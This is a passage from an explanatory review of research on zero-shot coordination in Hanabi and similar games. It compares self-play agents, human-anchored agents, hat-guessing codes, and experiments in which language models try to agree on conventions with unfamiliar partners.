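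The 22.23 points that piKL3 averaged with human experts are even harder to compare with self-play scores, because they reflect the experts' mistakes and whatever the two partners did not know about each other. The relevant comparison is a self-play agent's score with the same experts, which nobody has tested. Board game club members averaged 9.15 with a self-play agent, even with partial scoring. Compatibility therefore lowers scores when an agent plays with copies of itself, but so far it has raised them when the team includes a person.

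### What search adds, and what it assumes

The two-player record comes from adding search to a self-play policy. In SPARTA, the search method that Jacob and colleagues later adapted, all players first agree on a shared policy, called the blueprint. If only one player searches, that player departs from the blueprint only when another action scores higher in simulated games by a set margin. The partner doesn't need to know about the search, because the simulations include the responses of a partner who follows the blueprint.

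When both players search, each must work out what the other's search would have chosen for every hand the other might be looking at. Otherwise a player will draw the wrong conclusion from an unexpected move. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, put the number of possible histories in Hanabi at up to about 10 million. As Grooten and colleagues describe the method, the players must also share a random seed before the game.

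SPARTA still searches over only one move at a time, so it misses pairs of moves that are good only together. For example, Alice's unusual hint may help only if Bob answers it with a play that he would not make under the blueprint. Fickinger and colleagues look for such pairs by retraining the policy network during the game, starting from what both players know. This search raised their blueprint's average score from 24.23 to 24.62. A move took about 180 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for SPARTA with one searching player.

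The extra 0.39 points thus require more prior agreement than the blueprint does. Each player could in principle repeat the search independently, since it uses only public information, but Fickinger and colleagues ran it once and gave both players the result to keep the engineering simple. A human partner could neither repeat the search nor be given its result.

### Hat-guessing codes

The record scores for three to five players come from a code that people designed. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox and colleagues, 2015) takes the idea from a puzzle in which five people wear red or blue hats and see every hat but their own. They guess their own colours aloud in turn. The first person can say "blue" if the number of blue hats on the other four is odd and "red" if it is even, so that each of the others can work out their own colour. On average 4.5 of the five guesses are right,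 compared with 2.5 if everyone guesses at random.

In Hanabi, a player's hand takes the place of the hat. In Cox and colleagues' recommendation strategy, five players hold four cards each, and a fixed list of priorities assigns each hand a number from 0 to 7. Numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" the same cards. Each player can calculate everyone else's number but not their own.

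There are also eight kinds of hint. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player clockwise stands for 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same players stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7. The player giving the hint adds up the four numbers in view, divides by 8, and gives the hint that stands for the remainder.

Suppose Alice sees that Bob's number is 2, Cathy's is 5, Dan's is 0 and Eve's is 6. The sum is 13, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, so she names one of the colours in Cathy's hand. Each listener then subtracts the other three listeners' numbers from 5, adding 8 until the result is between 0 and 7, to get their own number.

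| Listener | Numbers in view | 5 minus their sum | Result | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 5, 0, 6 | −6 | 2 | Play third card |
| Cathy | 2, 0, 6 | −3 | 5 | Discard second card |
| Dan | 2, 5, 6 | −8 | 0 | Play first card |
| Eve | 2, 5, 0 | −2 | 6 | Discard third card |

One hint has told four people what to do. A choice among eight hints carries three bits of information, but each listener gets a different three bits, because each already knows the other listeners' numbers. The four together receive twelve. (A player whose recommendation is to discard gives a new hint instead if the team has a token left.)

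This saving needs several listeners. With only one, there are no other numbers to subtract, so the trick gains nothing. Bard and colleagues' benchmark includes WTFWThat, which uses a more elaborate hat code. They report that it averages 24.89 with five players but only 19.45 with two, well below the hand-written SmartBot.

The more elaborate code, which Cox and colleagues call the information strategy, describes cards and leaves the choice of move to the player. For each hand, the players work out from public information which card is most likely to be playable and which identities it could still have. They divide those identities into eight groups, and the hint tells the owner which group the card belongs to. If a card has 16 possible identities and three are already useless, those three form one group, the next six get a group each, and the remaining seven share the last group. The owner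 then learns the card's exact identity if it falls in any of the six single-identity groups.

In a million simulated five-player games, the recommendation strategy averaged 23.00 and the information strategy 24.68. For comparison, Cox and colleagues simulated players who followed a simple set of rules but cheated by looking at their own cards. These players averaged 24.87, and Cox and colleagues wondered whether any legal strategy could beat that. WTFWThat did by a small margin, and adding SPARTA raised its score to the 24.94 in the first table.

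A player who has not learned the code can lose lives and mislead the others. Suppose Cathy knows only H-Group's conventions. When told that one of her cards is blue, she assumes it is playable and plays it. If the code was recommending a discard, her hand had no playable card, so she loses a life unless Bob's play has just made the card playable. The others also decode her hints as numbers she never meant to send. If her hints were spread evenly over the eight kinds, they would produce the right recommendations about one time in eight.

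Hardly anyone has measured how badly the recommendation strategy does with unfamiliar partners. Bard and colleagues did not run this test on HatBot, their benchmark version of the strategy. They assumed "without further evidence" that mixed teams with hand-coded agents would do as badly as the ones they had tried with SmartBot.

Learning agents can also use such codes if the designer supplies them. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which an agent chooses a message and a table shared by all players translates it into a hint. One version draws the table at random before training. In another, the agents first learn to talk over a free channel, and the designers then fit their messages to hints, for example with a hat code. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 24.91 in Hanabi, compared with 23.81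 for the best earlier learning algorithm in their comparison. The random table is the kind of arbitrary prior agreement that zero-shot coordination rules out.

### Three things "alien" can mean

The word "alien" can refer to three separate properties of play like this. A practice is arbitrary if a different one would have worked as well, hard to follow if people who know the rule still can't carry it out at the table, and unfamiliar if people don't currently play that way.

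| Practice | Arbitrary | Hard to follow | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the right | Yes | No | No |
| Naming red to mean "play your newest card" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommendation strategy | In its numbering | Probably not, after practice | Yes |
| Information strategy | In its numbering | Yes | Yes |

Cox and colleagues believe that people can use one of the two hat codes, the recommendation strategy, "with just a little practice", and Bard and colleagues agree that people could learn it. Both groups consider the other code, the information strategy, impractical for people because it requires so much bookkeeping. The information strategy scores 1.68 points higher, which is a rough estimate of what five people lose because they can't calculate like a computer, even if they agree on a strategy beforehand.

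Each property also needs a different remedy. Partners can settle an arbitrary choice with one sentence before the game, and Other-Play makes that sentence unnecessary when the colours are interchangeable. Practice can make an unfamiliar strategy familiar. If a strategy is too hard, someone has to simplify it, which usually lowers the score.

piKL anchors an agent to human play with a penalty that grows as a move becomes rarer in human games, whatever the reason. A private signal and a sound move that nobody has thought of yet get the same penalty if they are equally rare. Only the estimated score can distinguish them, and that estimate comes from simulations with a partner who may understand neither.

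### Could people learn an agent's conventions?

A defender of self-play could argue that its conventions are discoveries that partners should learn. The strongest agents trained with the Bayesian Action Decoder used a hint of either of two colours to mean "play your newest card", a useful rule that a beginner could memorise in a minute. Hanabi players already learn much larger sets of conventions from one another, such as H-Group's. If a designer published an agent's conventions as a guide, the arbitrary choices in them would do no harm.

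The first difficulty is writing the guide, because a trained network does not contain a list of rules. Bard and colleagues had to infer their agents' conventions from tables of moves. Those tables show tendencies, so a person who learned them would not know the exceptions. The exceptions matter most with agents that treat a hand as impossible because of a single move.

Learning the guide may also bring little benefit. In two-player games, agents that never agreed on a code scored within 0.05 points of low-entropy agents that shared one. This suggests that most of the value comes from efficient signalling of some kind, and very little from the particular private code that one training run happened to reach. There is more to gain with five players, but the best code there is the hat code, which self-play did not find.

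No Hanabi experiment described here taught people an agent's conventions and then measured the result. The closest evidence is that experts who played repeatedly with the plain best response to a clone scored higher than a different group of experts did in a single game, though learning is only one possible explanation. Any learning had to come from the games alone, because Hu and colleagues had switched off the platform's chat and replay functions. Hanabi players normally develop conventions through discussion and review, so the experiment probably understates what people could learn.

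Chess offers a more direct test of teaching. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in some of those positions, then solved new ones better than before. So experts can learn at least some unfamiliar ideas from a self-play agent. Unlike a chess idea, though, a Hanabi signal is useful only once the partner has learned it too.

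### Diplomacy with and without human data

The same question arises in Diplomacy, which mixes cooperation and competition. Seven players each command a European power, write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. Players gain ground mainly by supporting one another's units, so they need allies. In the no-press version they can't send messages, so they have to show their intentions through their orders.

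*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), by Anton Bakhtin, David Wu and colleagues, describes DORA, an agent trained without human data. The team reports that DORA outperformed people in a popular two-player variant where one side's gain is the other's loss, which fits the guarantee that self-play has in such games. They also trained a version for all seven players and found evidence that its strategy was incompatible with that of agents whose training had started from human games. They concluded that the full game probably has several equilibria, and that self-play alone may not be enough to surpass people at it.

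The two results show that strength and compatibility are different, since the same general method had trouble only where a good move depended on how other players would interpret it.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), a later paper from a team that again included Bakhtin and Wu, describes an agent called Diplodocus. It learned by self-play with an added penalty for departing from a policy that imitated people. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than any other participant who played more than two games. They ranked first and third in a rating model similar to the one used in chess.

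So an anchored agent can still plan better than the people it imitates, even though the anchor restricts the kind of strategy it uses. This matches the Hanabi result in which most of the improvement over the clone came from avoiding serious mistakes. The tournament measured how well Diplodocus did when people filled most of the seats, so it doesn't show that Diplodocus found the best possible strategy for seven copies of itself.

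### Driving

Human drivers already share conventions for most of the arbitrary choices in traffic. *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) uses those conventions by training simulated drivers in self-play with a small penalty for departing from a policy learned from 30 minutes of human driving. The drivers reached their goals 93 per cent of the time, left the road 3.5 per cent and collided 3 per cent. They also resembled recorded human drivers and did considerably better on indirect measures of coordination with people, especially in scenes where vehicles had to react to each other.

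Thirty minutes of human data is far too little to teach an agent to drive well. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid experiment and the 2026 driving work with a "pinch" of human data, the agent gained most of its skill through self-play and learned from the human examples which habits to expect.

A 2025 result suggests that the human-data anchor may sometimes be unnecessary. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human data. It beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks that include recorded real-world scenes with human drivers. They also judged its driving realistic compared with human references.

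A road map contains much of what a Hanabi player has to guess, so this need not contradict the experience with Hanabi. Lanes have directions, and signals show who should wait. An agent that learns to follow the map will share many conventions with people who follow the same map, though neither has learned them from the other. The environment fixes these arbitrary choices, so separate training runs can't settle them differently.

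The benchmark evidence is also limited because a driver in a recording can't react to a car that was not there at the time. Such a test shows whether the new car can cope with people's behaviour, but not whether people would understand the car's. The second question matters as much as the first when two drivers meet at a narrow gap and each watches for a sign that the other will give way.

### When an anchor costs something

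Anchoring an agent to human play sacrifices little when human habits are about as good as the alternatives. Driving on the right is no worse than driving on the left, so a penalty for driving on the left sacrifices nothing. Anchoring also sacrifices little when most of the possible improvement doesn't require the partner to understand anything new. For example, an agent that avoids a careless play on the last life raises the team's score whether or not the partner notices.

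Compatibility lowers the score more when the better strategy, like the hat code, requires several players to change together. Each coded hint is an ordinary legal hint, and people may well give similar ones. But an agent that uses the code alone scores worse than one that hints normally, because nobody decodes its hints. An anchored partner has no reason to start decoding, and neither agent's search will find the code by changing one player's moves at a time. Five agents that only ever play with one another would therefore lose points for compatibility with human partners they never meet. The loss could reach 1.35 points, the gap between the record and the best cross-play average, if they ended up playing no better than separately trained agents.

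The anchor is a mistake for such a team, and also for a program that plays two-player games like chess or Go, where surprising moves can be strong. For an agent with human partners, the decision depends on whether those partners can be expected to learn. A stranger can't be expected to learn in a single game, so the agent should keep to familiar signals even if better ones exist. Regular partners could adopt a set of conventions as large as H-Group's, but a fixed penalty against unfamiliar moves would stop the agent from proposing one. Hu and colleagues suggest an anchor that adapts to each player over repeated games, which would partly solve this because the anchor could loosen as the partner's habits changed. The agent still couldn't introduce new habits unless the designer also let it explain what a new signal meant.

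## Do language models trained on human text avoid the problem?

Self-play agents invent private codes partly because they start without human habits. A large language model learns many of these habits from human writing, which probably includes Hanabi guides. Two models from different companies learn from similar text, so they might agree on conventions without recorded games or practice together.

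This works only if one convention is more common than the others in human writing about the situation. That is true of which side of the road to drive on in a given country, but it may not be true of a game that hardly anyone has played.

### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested the idea on nine small games, many of them from earlier research on zero-shot coordination. They built two kinds of agent, neither of which practises the game first. A text agent reads a description of the game, its own role and the moves so far, then names its next move. A code agent reads only the description and writes a Python program with a policy for each seat. In the prompts, the researchers told agents that they would meet independently made partners and asked them to aim for a high score with them. They also warned the code agents that incompatible conventions often cause poor coordination.

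For code agents, self-play means the two halves of one program play together. Hayler and colleagues also paired halves of programs that one model wrote on separate occasions, and halves of programs by different models. The table gives averages over five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2) in the five signalling games. The first column is what a sensible pair can earn without any convention.

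| Game | Without a convention | Self-play | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ten-round signalling | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Ten-round signalling, scrambled signals | 50 | 73.40 | 54.76 | 51.21 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

In three of the five games, programs by different models scored less together than they would have without trying to signal. In Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro's programs averaged 10 with one another but −1.63 with other models' programs, and GPT-5.2's averaged 9.54 with one another and −3.03 with others. The same-model averages are rough because each comes from only three pairs of programs. Still, they show how a model can use the same code from run to run even though other models don't share it.

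### Two "natural" meanings for one light

In Cat and Dog, Alice can use a light to tell Bob which animal she sees, or remove the wall for a guaranteed 5 points. In one game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, and considered removing the wall. It then decided that an action usually stands for the first option, so it turned the light on to mean "cat". GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning and called "on means dog" the natural convention. It guessed dog, and the pair lost 10 points.

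Gemini's reasoning identified the code as arbitrary but included no estimate of whether Bob was likely enough to read the light correctly for signalling to be worth the risk. Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures partly to weak reasoning about the partner's beliefs and partly to not recognising that no shared convention exists, and they say their experiments can't separate the two.

Each model also played the same position 100 times. When playing Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and two other models turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did better than most of the larger ones. They removed the wall as Alice and, as Bob, took the guaranteed half point when they saw only the light.

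Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. A model that always found the same code natural could then have used the light safely and scored 10. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time before it was told about the copy. Afterwards it did so only about 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception because it always used "on" for "cat" and could therefore coordinate with itself.

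Changing the wording also affected play, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the choice was between a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B removed it less often, and even less often when the whole description was in German.

Code agents often tried to choose a code by ordering the options. Some paired "cat" with "on" and "dog" with "off". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Even if everyone agreed on alphabetical order, the order would depend on the language, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

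### Do stronger models do better?

More reasoning did not help the smaller models. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points in Cat and Dog at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 0.86 at high. Hayler and colleagues found that with more effort, such models more often made up a shared convention and relied on their partner to follow it. They describe the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores (1.20, −0.75 and 0.41) have standard errors of about 1, too large to show a clear trend.

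Hayler and colleagues later tested three newer models as Alice. The table shows how often each model removed the wall; the rest of the time, it used the light.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

If Bob guesses correctly when he sees the animal and is right half the time when he sees only the light, Alice averages 5 points times the rate in the table. Claude Opus 5 would average 3.7 at high effort and 0 at low effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol would average less than 0.6 at any setting.

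Effort therefore helped the newer models, though newer models were not always better than their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while the newer Gemini model removed it more often than its predecessor. In a later test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played Alice in 20 games with four partners and scored exactly 5 in each, which is possible only if it removed the wall every time. Cat and Dog is a single game with a known answer, so these results are weak evidence of how the same models would coordinate elsewhere.

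### When the wording helps

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the agents got a working convention from the names of the options. This is a different game from the similarly named one that MacQueen and Wright used. Each player holds card 1 or card 2. The first player plays A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before picking from the same options. If both play B, they score 8 whatever their cards. To be sure of 10, the first player has to use A and C to signal which card they hold.

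Two codes are equally good, so a method that ignores labels would score 8. Nearly all the programs matched the letters to the numbers in order, with A for card 1 and C for card 2, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 when playing together. A more cautious program by GPT-5.2 always played B as first player, but as second player it could also interpret the code if its partner used it.

The original Tiny Hanabi has uneven payoffs, so only the reverse code, with A for card 2 and C for card 1, always earns 10. This code conflicts with alphabetical order. GPT-5.2 worked out the best code from the payoffs, while Claude Opus 4.5 used A for card 1 and B for card 2 and described this as natural. Pairs of different models averaged 6.48, less than they would have earned by always playing B.

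Hayler and colleagues built another game to isolate this conflict. One lever gives a reward of 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another has a big red arrow pointing at it. Players could coordinate on either one. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Other-Play was designed for a problem that excludes such outside cues, but here the arrow was enough to keep these agents from coordinating in an otherwise easy game.

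Text agents did best in Hint-Guess, where the cues in the text all suggest the same move. Each card has a number and a letter, such as 1B. Only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target, and the hinter shows one of their own cards to identify it. The obvious hint is an identical card, or else one that shares a number or letter with the target. If neither works, the hinter has to rely on elimination and show a card that doesn't match the guesser's other card. Four models gave the hint a person would give in every game that needed only one of these methods. In games that combined similarity with elimination, they did so 94 per cent of the time and won 92 per cent of the games.

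The language models' rare failures came from overly clever codes. GPT-5.4 held a 1B and was shown 1B, but guessed 1A because it had worked out a more efficient code in which 1B stood for something else. Code agents routinely devised such codes, sorting both hands and matching cards by position, and they scored poorly with one another.

Language models can also find solutions that ordinary reinforcement learning misses. In one game, Alice sees whether Bob's lever would release a tiger or a trampoline, and Bob sees only whether she jumps. Jumping earns a reward only if there is a trampoline and Bob releases it, so learners that change one player's moves at a time usually end up with Alice never jumping and Bob never pulling the lever. Several language models inferred that a jump must mean "trampoline". The rules allow only one sensible reading of the signal, so the models did not need an arbitrary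 convention.

### Hanabi itself

Hayler and colleagues also had language models play a reduced Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life, where the maximum score is 9. Agents trained with a high entropy bonus reach 7.7 in this game, and the language models scored far below that. Most of their failures happened because one player assumed a convention that the other did not.

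In one game, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held another yellow 1, which it knew to be a 1, and had just drawn a red 1. Gemini 3 Pro hinted the 1s, expecting GPT-5.2 to recognise the new card and play it. GPT-5.2 assumed that Gemini was following the Good Touch Principle and would not hint a useless card, so it concluded that both 1s were playable. It played the older one, which lost the only life and ended the game with a score of zero.

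A careful human partner would probably have named red, which touches only the useful card. GPT-5.2 applied a convention of experienced players without being told about it, so it had apparently learned something about Hanabi from human text. Gemini 3 Pro either had not learned that convention or did not apply it. A convention that only one partner follows can do more harm than one that neither follows, because a player relying on the literal hint would have had no reason to be confident about either card.

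In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, on the full game with two to five players. Each team was made up of copies of one model and played ten games per team size. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points when the program listed what each card could still be. When the models had to track this themselves in notes from turn to turn, the four strongest scored about 1.2 to 3.7 points lower. Some of their low scores therefore reflect poor bookkeeping and aren't evidence about their conventions.

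Mixed teams did not collapse as mixed teams of self-play agents do. When the models kept their own notes, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Ramesh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and it covers only one pair of models. Shared human habits could explain the result. But agents that score 11 to 15 points may also signal so little beyond the literal content of their hints that a partner has little to misread.

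The scoring also favours such teams. Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing their last life, which hides some of the damage from misunderstandings. Hayler and colleagues raise the same objection. Results also depend heavily on the test. Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 points for two copies of DeepSeek-R1, compared with 6 in an earlier benchmark.

Other researchers represent the game as text but still train agents to play it. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar and colleagues (2025) trained R3D2, a Q-learning agent, on text descriptions of Hanabi positions so that one network can play with different numbers of players. Ramesh and colleagues report that it scores 20 or more in self-play with two to four players and about 18 with five. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned on expert games, which helped a Q-learning agent learn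 from fewer games. In both cases the skill comes largely from training on Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues also raised the score of a small 4-billion-parameter model from about 4.8 to 12.3 points by training it on moves that a language model had rated. They tested it with copies of itself, so the gain doesn't show that it would play better with unfamiliar partners.

### A shared written principle

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers who can't agree on conventions should agree on a short text about how to treat conventions, called a coordination-friendly definition, and add it to their agents' prompts. Their hand-written version instructs an agent to reject a move or policy if it relies on a signal that an equivalent signal could replace, or on a division of roles that could be reversed. This expresses the idea behind Other-Play in words and fits Treutlein and colleagues' suggestion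 that designers might share high-level ideas but not seeds or code.

In Cat and Dog, the definition worked almost perfectly. When four models played in every combination of seats, every pair scored 5 in every game. Without the definition, the average score over the 16 combinations was 3.3. Examples of good coordination from three other games raised it to 4.3, but with only five games per combination, that gain could be chance. Among code agents, the definition raised the average score between different models from −0.51 to 4.46.

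The gains were smaller elsewhere. The definition reduced serious coordination failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, and in five for GPT-5.2. For code agents, it clearly helped only in Cat and Dog and in the game with the red arrow. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, it lowered the average score between different models from 9.53 to 7.10, because it discouraged a code that all the models would otherwise have shared.

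The definition can also make agents too cautious. The ten-round signalling game works like repeated Cat and Dog, and the players can learn a code from the first round's outcome. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points without the definition. With it, they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and averaged exactly 50. For two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, the average fell from 95.8 to 50. Whether this caution is a mistake depends on the partner. Code agents from different models averaged only 25.5 in this game without the definition, so a guaranteed 50 would have been much better.

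Some games can't be solved without an arbitrary choice. In one, two players have to cross a fragile bridge, which collapses at a loss of 1,000 points if both stay on it for more than one turn. One of them has to go first, but the rules don't specify which. With the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast's average loss fell from about 150 points to 16, but the share of games that counted as failures rose from 14 to 30 per cent because each player waited for the other. A player could avoid both outcomes by choosing at random whether to wait. One of GPT-5.2's programs did this without the definition.

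Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for a better definition by proposing changes and keeping those that raised scores between separately written programs in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. The resulting sentence tells agents to prefer moves that would be reasonable under several interpretations by the partner, and to avoid moves that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast's text agents more than the hand-written definition did, and brought modest gains when different models played together. Neither definition raised scores in the reduced Hanabi, probably because Hanabi has no safe move like removing the wall, and a team that takes hints only literally soon runs out of them.

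### Telling the agent which convention to use

A designer can also describe the convention in words. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) did this with an earlier generation of language models. A person writes an instruction, and a language model turns it into a preference for some moves over others. A smaller agent then learns Hanabi by reinforcement learning that favours the preferred moves. The preference replaces the clone of human players used in piKL, and because it comes from a written instruction, the method needs no recorded games.

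Given two different instructions, the method produced two strategies that people commonly use in two-player Hanabi. Players coordinated with the agents much better when they knew the instructions, and they judged that the agents followed those instructions. Because the person and the agent both learn the convention from the same instruction, there is no need to extract a guide from a trained network.

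A language model can also read a convention guide without further training, but following it is harder. When Dizdarević and colleagues added a description of H-Group's conventions to DeepSeek-R1's prompt, its average score with their human proxies in two-player games nearly doubled. That was still less than half the score of an off-belief learning agent that had no exposure to the conventions. With three players, the description made no measurable difference. DeepSeek-R1 is now old, and newer models may follow written conventions more reliably.
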